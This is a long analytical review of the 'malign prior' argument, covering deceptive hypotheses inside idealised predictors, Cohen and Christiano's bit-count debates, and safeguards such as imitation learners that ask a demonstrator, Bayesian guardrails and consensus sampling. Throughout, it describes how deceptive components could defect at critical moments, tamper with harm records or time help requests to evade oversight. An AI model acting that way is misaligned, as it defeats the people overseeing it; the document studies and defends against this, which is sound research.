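Here $q$ is the probability that the agents attempt the scheme and guess the reading rule correctly, and $r$ is the probability that they choose this data stream. If one civilisation in 1,000 would try it, that adds about 10 bits to $L_D$. The ratio of deceptive to honest weight is $2^{L_H - L_D}$.

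The honest program's address has to distinguish the camera from every other place in the universe, including the insides of stars, while the agents choose only among data streams that feed important decisions. Christiano calculates that if one stream in a quadrillion is important, the agents save $\log_2 10^{15}$, or about 50 bits. Xu suggests more conservatively that one decision in 1,000 is important, which saves about 10 bits.

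The choice of machine gives a second saving. The agents can ignore everyone whose prior uses a machine that makes the agents' own universe complicated, since they would have little influence over that prior. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

Estimates of the description lengths are even rougher. For Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule, Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for an 8-by-8 starting pattern and 2 for a reading rule. Nobody has shown a starting pattern of that size that leads to intelligent life. Xu then widens the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The width of this range matters more than its midpoint, because it spans almost 8,000 bits and a difference of 30 bits is enough to decide which hypothesis dominates.

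Charlie Steiner expected to find that the prior was safe, but changed his mind after working through the numbers in 2022. He estimated that it takes a few hundred bits to specify the laws of physics and a few thousand to specify a simple computer's design. The largest item was the code that singles out one observer among all similar ones, which he thought could exceed 100 million bits. A commenter objected that the observable universe contains only about $10^{185}$ of the smallest meaningful volumes, so specifying a location takes a few hundred bits. Steiner replied that the code must also identify a branch of the quantum wavefunction.

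Most of that disagreement cancels out, because the agents also have to pick out the same observer. How much shorter their code can be depends on the share of similar observers who use the prior. Steiner concluded that their code is much shorter, and that they will control the prediction, if only one person in the universe ever uses the prior, but that it is no shorter if everyone does. Their advantage may be smaller than this in a branching universe, because someone who consults the prior once would do so in many branches, with different data in each, and the agents would have to specify the branch too.

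### What the simulated agents could know

The agents never see their program's output, so they don't know which reading rule it uses. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Michael Cohen argued that this leaves them with almost no control over the output, because for every program that records some event as a 1, an equally short program records it as a 0. Christiano replied that this halves the honest hypothesis's weight as well, and that the agents only need to do better than the camera. People built the camera without thinking about reading rules, whereas the agents can write their data in many places that simple rules would read.

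The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a computable program can't calculate it or fully simulate anyone who uses it, and would have to study people who use a practical approximation instead. If that approximation includes the agents' own program, they must simulate a universe that contains a simulation of themselves, which always runs behind the original. By the time they found the moment when someone reads their output, that moment would already have passed for them. A practical predictor would also penalise slow programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before its first useful output is extremely slow. So the agents could influence the ideal prior but not understand it well enough to use that influence, or they could understand a practical prior but have no weight in it.

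Steiner's post contains a partial answer. Suppose the people being studied live in a universe that is computable except for a device that answers questions about the prior. The agents can simulate that universe up to the first question and copy the data stream from there. For later questions they can guess the device's answers, which takes one extra bit for each bit of answer. Honest programs can't compute the answers either, so they need the same number of extra bits.

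One commenter replied to nostalgebraist more generally that influencing a process takes less work than running it. For example, an expert on a government panel of ten can guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended the use of idealised models, which assume that the agents approximate the prior well. Nostalgebraist answered that small approximation errors can completely change a system's behaviour, as the thin layer of air next to a wing does, and that self-referring systems seem likely to be this sensitive. Neither had a worked model of agents who reason about an approximation that contains them.

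### Imitation learners and a rival without agents

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter defend learners trained to act as a human would. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took over and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. They conclude that arguments that such learners pose an existential risk need a high degree of rigour, and they rebut six, including Christiano's.

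Their main reply to Christiano is that a third hypothesis is shorter than the one with agents. If the agents choose from some distribution over important, exploitable data streams, a program could sample from that distribution directly. It would save as many bits on the address, without needing a second universe, a reading rule or a motive. It would also be honest, since it contains no agents waiting to write a false continuation.

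An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the plain physical hypothesis takes 1,000 bits. Each rival uses 50 fewer bits for the address, but the direct one needs 30 bits to define "important" and the one with agents needs 40 to specify the agents.

| Hypothesis | Length | Share of the three hypotheses' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and a full address | 1,000 bits | 0.0001% |
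| Direct sampling of important data streams | 980 bits | 99.9% |
| Simulated agents who copy important data streams | 990 bits | 0.1% |

If the definition of "important" took 50 bits instead of 30, the agents would have 99.8% of the weight.

In the 2021 exchange, Cohen guessed the actual numbers. Cohen was 50% confident that each estimate would fall within the range below after another hour of work.

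| What the program must account for | Cohen's guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
| The output has not begun before they act | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 bits | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1 to 12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96 bits** | |
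| **Direct program** | **30 bits** | 18 to 100 |

The difference of 66 bits would make the deceptive hypothesis negligible, at about one part in $10^{20}$. During the discussion Cohen lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which still leaves a difference of 51. Christiano noted that the two decisions together imply that only one civilisation in a million would try the scheme, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also thought the direct program would have a simpler counterpart, which could search possible worlds for some conspicuous pattern that agents might produce on purpose, rather than for important data streams. Cohen tentatively guessed that these two searches differ by at most 8 to 15 bits.

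Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with agents were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives. They also doubt that intelligent beings would bother with a scheme that takes so many resources and can't be verified. But they don't calculate any program lengths, and a hypothesis can be less likely than its rival and still be dangerous. If the direct hypothesis is only 10 bits shorter, the agents keep about 0.1% of the weight, which is a serious risk when a system faces thousands of critical moments. Their reply doesn't depend on imitation, since it would also apply to the camera. Their opening argument does, but it is about how good the imitation will be overall and doesn't rule out a single bad act.

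The paper also disputes that an imitator would develop deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until its trainers can no longer modify it. To deceive its trainers, an agent inside the network would need to believe that its world continues after the next training update, and nothing in its task requires that belief. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. A constant "yes" would do this just as well, so training should gradually replace the agent with something simpler. Cohen and Hutter say this second argument isn't decisive, because it depends on the network's architecture. They don't offer the same reassurance about systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they think regulators should restrict such systems.

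### More data, and decisions without feedback

John Wentworth argued in a review of Xu's post that enough data should solve the problem. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than the Solomonoff prior in any computable world, so agents who use their predictions for anything but accuracy eventually lose their influence. Wentworth noted that this guarantee fails if the world contains another Solomonoff predictor or reacts to the predictions, but he thought better theories of those cases would probably remove the deceptive agents too.

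Christiano replied that the agents can save their false predictions for important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback. He agreed that the problem would not matter if the learner got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. Wentworth's guarantee limits the total error, but the agents need only one false prediction to cause a catastrophe.

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a slower form of protection. Agents can intervene without adding much complexity only at moments with short descriptions, and because there are few short descriptions, such moments become rarer over time. A predictor that keeps observing no intervention should eventually learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. Wyeth expects this learning to be very slow and thinks the possibility of interference could affect predictions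 for many years, especially around important moments.

### Simulation arguments and changes to the prior

David Matolcsi (2024) claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that Christiano's reasoning doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. He imagines humans asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. The oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take little compute, so it is probably in one. It works out what most simulators would want, expects them to reward surrender with a favorable observation, and predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

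In this version, the number of copies matters instead of the length of programs. A million simulations for each real decision have the same effect as a 20-bit advantage. Matolcsi says that the Solomonoff prior only supplies a way to count observers in an infinite universe, where one simulation in an easily described place can outweigh many others. He argues that the humans should have asked for expected value rather than the odds, weighting each possibility by what depends on it, because a decision affects far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes few resources to run. This removes much of the simulators' influence even if the oracle is right about the odds.

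Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, people should too, and that this would be correct reasoning rather than an attack. He changed his mind because the prior doesn't include the assumption that the learner is part of the world it predicts, whereas people already know that whatever does the predicting must be a computer or a brain. Under the prior, data from a robot's sensor is no more likely than data from inside a star, so a hypothesis in which agents single out decision-makers gets undeserved credit for explaining why the data comes from a robot. This is also an answer to Cohen and Hutter's point about people's own lives, since people don't reason from this prior.

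Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, in which a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of Earth, each about as easy to describe as the real one. The combined weight of the copies is limited, because the weights of all the addresses in one universe sum to at most 1. If the two universes are otherwise equally simple, the simulations' advantage over the honest hypothesis is at most the length, in bits, of the honest hypothesis's address.

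Vanessa Kosoy thinks the remedy is to change the prior. Kosoy's review of Xu's post argues that the attack works against any powerful learner that favors simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which universes produce agents. Such hypotheses need "bridge rules", which connect the physical world to what the learner observes, and deceptive hypotheses have an advantage because they need fewer bits to specify these rules. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses about the physical world alone. By Kosoy's account, deceptive hypotheses would remain but lose their astronomical advantage. A learner could then protect itself by acting only when it is confident enough.

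Christiano doubted that removing the bridge rules would bring the honest hypothesis close enough to the deceptive ones. A confidence threshold is useless if deceptive hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. If a learner asks a human for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, any remaining gap would make it ask more questions. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what a deceptive hypothesis could explain about them that the true one couldn't. Kosoy also suspected that the learner and its user could be proved to agree, but had neither a proof nor a precise statement of the theorem.

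Xu discusses two other changes. The first is the "speed prior", which also penalises running time and so should count against programs that simulate the whole history of a universe. Evan Hubinger counters that a fast program can still search for and run something less efficient than itself, which leaves some computation for deception. The second lets precise historical data determine which universal machine the learner uses, so that agents elsewhere can't predict it without a lot of computation. This fails if some agents can simulate the history in enough detail or can coordinate across all the machines.

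### Learners with limited computation

No real learner can run a program that simulates a universe for billions of years. For the argument to apply, the learner must either reason about the agents without simulating them or find a program that contains such agents but takes much less computation to run.

Kosoy has the first route in mind. A learner might work out general facts about which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations want, much as Matolcsi's oracle does. Steiner thinks this would be hard even in theory because, without running the agents' program, it is difficult to determine how their wishes affect a particular string of bits. He regards the whole problem as mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that can answer questions about the universal prior.

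The second route requires the inner agents to predict better than the learner's other hypotheses with the same amount of compute. Christiano considers this a sign that something has already gone wrong, because a learner that contains agents much smarter than itself is using its resources badly. He thinks the flaw in the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its error is still bounded relative to the best program within those limits. But an exact simulation of our universe would exceed any feasible time limit, so the true hypothesis is excluded and realizability fails. The learner must choose among approximations, and one of these might be an inner learner with its own aims. The commenters disagreed about whether the error bound rules this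 out. A bound on total error can't rule it out by itself, because an inner learner could predict well until one false prediction served its aims. Xu reports that Christiano has made roughly the same argument about the prior implicit in neural networks. Whether trained networks approximate such a prior is a separate question.

The mathematics establishes how length determines prior weight, why the weight ratio stays constant while two hypotheses match, and how large the total error can be. Christiano's conclusion also depends on several claims that its defenders support with estimates and intuition instead of theorems:

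- Some short program produces agents who can control what a simple reading rule records.
- Enough of those agents would choose to do so. Christiano says that this depends on decision theory, because the agents' choice has to be connected to the conclusions of someone who is only reasoning about them. If no agents see that as a reason to act, he concedes, the argument fails.
- The resulting program is shorter than every honest program that fits the data equally well, including the direct one that Cohen and Hutter describe.
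- The result carries over from the uncomputable prior to a learner that someone could build.

The third claim is especially hard to settle. Writing a program for a hypothesis gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest program, but no general method can find that shortest program. An explicit deceptive program would therefore not show whether a shorter honest one exists.

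## Learners that act only when the leading hypotheses agree

Even if deceptive hypotheses have substantial prior weight, a learner can limit the harm they cause by acting only when its leading hypotheses agree. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner copies a human demonstrator when its leading hypotheses agree about what the demonstrator would do, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose.

### The rule for acting and asking

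The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight, from highest to lowest. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the sum of its own weight and the weights of all the hypotheses above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to that action. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

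This example uses invented numbers and $\alpha = 0.05$. The last three columns give the probabilities of replying, waiting and doing harm.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Weight ÷ running total | Ordinary moment | Critical moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Honest 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| Deceptive | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
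| Honest 3 (not in the top set) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| **Imitator** | | | 0.7, 0.2, 0 (asks: 0.1) | 0, 0, 0 (asks: 1) |

At the critical moment, a posterior mixture would do harm with 8% probability. The imitator always asks the demonstrator instead, and the answer reduces the deceptive hypothesis's weight to zero. A deceptive hypothesis in the top set can therefore prevent an action but can't cause one, and one outside the top set has no effect. This protection lasts as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

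### What the theorems guarantee

Under realizability, the true hypothesis probably stays in the top set. It must be in the set whenever its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$, because the running total can't exceed 1. If its prior weight is $w$, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. With $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the true hypothesis has at least a 99% chance of never leaving the set.

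The theorem on queries also needs only realizability. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

If the cubes of the imitator's query rate have a finite sum, the rate must approach zero, but the imitator may still query infinitely often. For example, the cubes of the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$ have a finite sum, but this rate gives about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the total keeps growing without limit.

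The theorem on unlikely events also assumes "fairness": the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let $p$ be the probability that some bad event would happen within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis always in the top set, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

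This goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of $\log(1/p)$.

An action that the demonstrator would never take has probability 0 under the true hypothesis, so the minimum is also 0, and asking the demonstrator can't produce it either. An action that the demonstrator takes with probability $p$ can become more likely, by a factor of at most $1+\theta_t$ at each step, because the imitator may either choose it or get it by asking. The theorem is needed for these actions because the factors can compound over a long run.

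Both bounds are extremely loose. With ten actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, $s$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$. The query theorem then allows the learner to ask on 10% of steps for $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ steps, or about 760 billion years at one step per second. The other theorem gives no useful bound for even a single step unless $p$ is below roughly one in $10^{100{,}000}$, although the simpler argument shows that one step can at most double $p$. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the query bound grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness of their approach.

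The imitator did far better than its bounds in the paper's toy example. It learned to write restaurant requests for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, and most steps needed no request. The imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, $s$ would be about $2 \times 10^{50}$. But none of these hypotheses was deceptive. Every wrong one gave the wrong probabilities for at least one client from the start, so it could be ruled out with ordinary data.

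### Why the number of queries can grow as 1/w

Error bounds for a posterior mixture usually grow as $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a learner that follows only the MAP hypothesis (maximum a posteriori, the one with the highest posterior weight), they grow as $1/w$. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses start with equal weight, one is true, and each of the others makes one wrong prediction, at its own step, and is then dropped. If ties are broken unluckily, the MAP learner follows the hypothesis that is about to err at every step, and makes 999 errors. The mixture gives the right output a probability of 999/1,000, then 998/999, and so on down to 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/1,000, so the mixture's total log loss is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

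Averaging doesn't protect the learner when all the wrong hypotheses make the same error. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described $N$ hypotheses, only one of them honest, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all $N-1$ bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad hypothesis predicts a wrong action and the rest predict the correct one. Every decision therefore initially splits the hypotheses $N-1$ to one, and the learner can't tell whether the one is honest. It has to keep querying until the catastrophic decision has passed, which can take $N$ queries. If each hypothesis has prior weight $w$, then $N = 1/w$. For $w = 2^{-30}$, that is about a billion queries, whereas a logarithmic bound would allow about 30.

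Cohen agreed that the number of queries can grow at least this fast, but expected real learning to begin with a logarithmic phase. Cohen argued that at the start, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the true one would fail to predict an ordinary paragraph of text. If every observation halves the weight of the rivals, a combined advantage of $2^{1000}$ disappears after about 1,000 observations. The remaining rivals can predict well but err on purpose. From then on, the number of queries would depend on the ratio of deceptive to honest prior weight, and Cohen thought a number proportional to that ratio was acceptable.

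Christiano replied that if the argument relies on the early phase, that phase needs its own theorem, and that an overhead proportional to the ratio could be unworkable. He wouldn't be surprised if, among hypotheses a trillion bits long, the honest one needed 100 bits more than a deceptive one. Cohen expected the honest one to be shorter, because a deceptive hypothesis must both compute the true answer and decide when to give a false one. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

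Cohen also pointed out that a single deceptive hypothesis requires one query however much weight it has, because the demonstrator's answer removes it as soon as it defects. Christiano responded that if a deceptive hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, about $2^{100}$ variants of it would also be shorter than the honest one, since one can add useless bits to it. One query removes all the variants that defect at that moment, so the total number of queries depends on how widely the variants' defections are spread over time.

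### Kosoy's bound

Kosoy sketched an algorithm with a much better bound for a simplified case with two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses, where the learner takes the more probable action. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the deceptive ones have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$, then adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that support each action. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than $\epsilon$, which is more than the deceptive hypotheses could account for, or if all the remaining hypotheses support the same action. Otherwise it asks.

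When the learner asks, the two sides are within $\epsilon$ of each other, so at first each answer removes about half of the surviving weight. After about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ queries, only about $\epsilon$ is left. Each later answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$, which can happen about $\epsilon/\delta$ times. The total is therefore roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

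| Deceptive weight $\epsilon$ | True weight $\delta$ | Early queries | Later queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-30}$ | 20 | 1,024 |
| $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ | 20 | about 1 million |
| $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-120}$ | 20 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The first row gives about 1,044 queries in total, compared with the billion that $1/w$ would allow. The last row is the case that worries Christiano, where the ratio is $2^{100}$. A learner making a billion queries per second would need 40 trillion years.

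Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settles the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow as $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$, because deceptive hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of openly contradicting the truth. That would turn the first row's 1,024 into about a million. The sketch also assumes that a predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe, but a commenter in the same discussion noted that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

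### Guardrails and groups of models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same top set in a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. Here each hypothesis is a theory of the world that gives a proposed action some probability of causing harm, and the guardrail takes the highest probability in the top set. If $\alpha$ is less than 1% of the true theory's prior weight, there is at least a 99% chance that the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. A deceptive theory can make the guardrail block a safe action but can't make it approve a dangerous one. The honest component must be right about both the data and the harm, and have a prior weight above zero.

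The paper applies this to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records it. While the recording works, they fit the data equally well, so their weight ratio stays constant, just as it does for an honest and a deceptive hypothesis. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be in the top set. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

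Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten options, where an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories' harm estimates, and sometimes had both more explosions and lower rewards. The game contained no deceptive theories, so the experiment measured how much reward the agent lost through caution but did not test whether the guardrail protects against deception, which is its main benefit.

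Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the hypotheses inside one learner with $k$ separate generative models. They assume at least $s$ of these are safe but do not know which. The algorithm picks a model at random and samples an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. Otherwise it tries again, and it abstains after $R$ rejections. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

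Suppose two of three models give a harmful sentence a probability of one in a million, and the third always produces it. Sampling from a model chosen at random produces the sentence about a third of the time. With $s = 2$, each round of consensus sampling produces it with a probability of only one in a million, so ten rounds produce it at most one time in 100,000. The method doesn't require anyone to define harm or identify the bad model. It could also help against backdoors (harmful behaviours that an attacker trains into a model to appear only on certain inputs), because the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models.

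Safe models don't have to match any true process exactly, which is a weaker requirement than realizability. But the algorithm is useful only if a majority of models are safe and give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2 (the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities), the algorithm abstains at most 12% of the time with $R = 20$. For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models can be exponentially small. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never output an image with a hidden number, and abstentions fell from 37% with $R = 1$ to zero with $R = 4$. The test was easy because the bad source gave its own images a probability of 1 and everything else 0.

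### Whether the truth is in the top set

Cohen's post argues that realizability is more plausible for imitation than for modelling the whole world, because an imitator can be larger than the person it imitates. Demski disagrees in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Even if a person's behaviour is entirely deterministic, an exact copy of their brain would be one hypothesis among an enormous number, since just 100 neurons with ten configurations each give $10^{100}$ possibilities. Demski also suspects that the best hypothesis would sometimes fall behind a lucky competitor. Under realizability, a small enough $\alpha$ makes this unlikely, but if the honest hypothesis is only an approximation, it can steadily lose weight to a better-fitting rival until it drops out of the leading set.

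Cohen and colleagues suggest that if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator may rarely cause it too, but they have not proved this. They also have no general method for estimating $w$, which developers need in order to choose $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too high, the true hypothesis may be excluded from the leading hypotheses, and if it is too low, the imitator constantly asks the demonstrator for help.

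Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the learner a measure of how similar two situations are instead of a Bayesian posterior. The learner asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The paper proves that the learner's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible. The honest component is the mentor, whom the learner can always ask. The proof still needs a form of realizability, because the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes that what works in one situation works nearly as well in similar ones. A critical moment that closely resembles ordinary situations but needs a completely different response would violate that assumption.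 Learning can also be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on total shortfall after $T$ steps grows as $T^{21/22}$, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

### Whether asking is safe

All of these methods need a safe fallback for when the hypotheses disagree. Demski thinks the approach fails here, because a deceptive hypothesis can control when the system asks for help. It could make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or time a request for when the human is likely to give poor feedback. Developers can't solve this by keeping the system in a safe environment until it has finished learning, since there is no computable limit on how long that might take.

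A deceptive hypothesis loses weight with each badly timed query. If it assigns probability 0 to the demonstrator's actual choice, the answer eliminates it. If it assigns that choice probability one half when the honest hypotheses assign it 1, it makes the system ask half the time, and each answer only halves its weight relative to theirs. If it started with the same weight as a single honest hypothesis and $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, it could cause about 26 such queries before dropping out of the top set.

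Kalai and colleagues quantify a similar kind of influence. In consensus sampling, the unsafe models' control over one response is equivalent to choosing among $R$ answers drawn from the safe models, or abstaining. With $R = 15$, that is at most four bits of information. This limit is strict for a single response, but a million responses could carry up to four million bits.

Abstaining also makes a system less useful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of consensus sampling that returns one of the rejected answers after $R$ rejections instead of abstaining. In its experiments, this version was both safer and more useful than the original. But its risk bound adds the chance of reaching this forced choice multiplied by the chance that the chosen answer is unsafe. If each round has a 0.1% chance of accepting an answer, ten rounds lead to a forced choice 99% of the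 time. Reducing that to 1% takes about 4,600 rounds, and the rest of the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee is weakest when the safe models disagree most.

Christiano also objected that if many AI systems defer to humans, they might all stop and wait at the same moment. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project to research how to organise the world, instead of immediately deploying many systems that depend on human answers.

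### The cost of running many hypotheses

A learner has to evaluate every hypothesis in its top set before each action. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, a hundred million equally weighted hypotheses would all be in that set. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. If he is right, Kosoy's method could multiply the computation needed for every decision by $\epsilon/\delta$.

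A practical substitute is to train several neural networks and require them to agree. Demski estimates that if each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe network, about ten networks are enough for a high chance of including a safe one. If the runs were independent, ten networks would give a 65% chance and 44 would give a 99% chance. Demski worries more that the runs are not independent, because a flaw in the training method would probably affect all of them. Cohen accepted that such networks may make correlated errors, and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary training keeps several hypotheses in one network.

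*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one system to approximate the posterior mixture's answers directly. The system estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, and it withholds an answer if it predicts that answering would raise the odds of harm too much. No second system checks these predictions, so the safety argument has to rule out a deceptive predictor in another way. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare before training starts and that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. To cause harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not directly push it to do this.

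This proposal treats the posterior mixture itself as the honest component. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by what happens. If deceptive hypotheses held most of the weight, a perfect approximation of the posterior would reproduce their false predictions, and the system would still qualify as safe under the theorem.

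## Whether many deceptive hypotheses would defect at the same moment

A posterior mixture gives a harmful output a probability equal to the total weight of the hypotheses that favour that output at that moment. If 1,000 deceptive hypotheses have a weight of 0.01% each and all defect at the same moment with the same output, that output gets a probability of 10%. If each defects at a different moment, the probability is only about 0.01% at each of the 1,000 moments.

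Spreading out doesn't reduce the overall chance of harm if the mixture samples its outputs. Suppose the honest hypotheses have the other 90% of the weight, and the true outcome removes each deceptive hypothesis as soon as it defects. The chance of passing all 1,000 moments without a harmful output is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{1000}\frac{1-0.0001k}{1-0.0001(k-1)} = 0.9$$

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore 10% in both cases. Acting together can still be worse, since the whole 10% can fall on the most damaging moment. It also matters for a system that always takes the most probable output. If there were 6,000 such hypotheses, their combined 60% would determine the output when they acted together and would never do so if they spread out.

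For a learner that asks a demonstrator whenever its leading hypotheses disagree, the timing of defections mainly affects the number of queries. The last row of the table covers the case where the honest hypothesis has too little weight to be in the leading set, so all the leading hypotheses are deceptive.

| System | All defect at once, with the same output | Each defects at its own moment |
|---|---|---|
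| Samples from the mixture | 10% chance of harm at one moment | About 0.01% at each moment, 10% in total |
| Asks, with the honest hypothesis in the leading set | No harm, 1 query | No harm, 1,000 queries |
| Asks, with the honest hypothesis outside the leading set | Certain harm | A query each time, as long as other leading hypotheses still give the honest output |

If deceptive hypotheses defect at the same moment, they do more harm at that moment but lead to fewer queries in total than if they defect at different times. An argument that they would defect together is therefore reassuring about the number of queries but worrying for a mixture that makes none.

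### Spreading out as a public good

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano debated whether deceptive hypotheses would defect at the same moment or at different ones. They were in effect analysing a game in which each player is a deceptive hypothesis that simulates an agent with its own goal and picks one moment to defect. A successful defection gains more at some moments than at others. If the learner asks the demonstrator at the chosen moment, the player gains nothing and the answer eliminates it. The players can't communicate, and they play only once. Hypotheses with a moment written into their code make no choice, so their timing depends only on the prior.

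Cohen treated the deceptive hypotheses as players in a game and argued that spreading out their defections is a public good. Defections at many different moments use up the learner's access to the demonstrator, which helps players that defect later, but a player that causes an early query is eliminated before it can benefit. Each player should therefore choose the moment that suits it best. Because some moments are far more important than others, Cohen expected a decent fraction of the players to choose similar ones, and a single query would eliminate all those that defected at the same moment. For those players, the fast, logarithmic phase of learning would continue. The slow phase would involve only hypotheses that defect at random, moderately important times, and Cohen thought these hypotheses would have much less weight.

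Christiano's original argument relies on many different goals leading to the same strategy of well-timed false predictions. Cohen also argued that players that want different effects on the world must predict different false things. If the 1,000 hypotheses defect together but divide evenly among 50 false outputs, each output gets 0.2% probability. A mixture that samples its output still does harm 10% of the time if all 50 are harmful. The learner that asks is safer, because it would detect the disagreement even if every leading hypothesis were deceptive.

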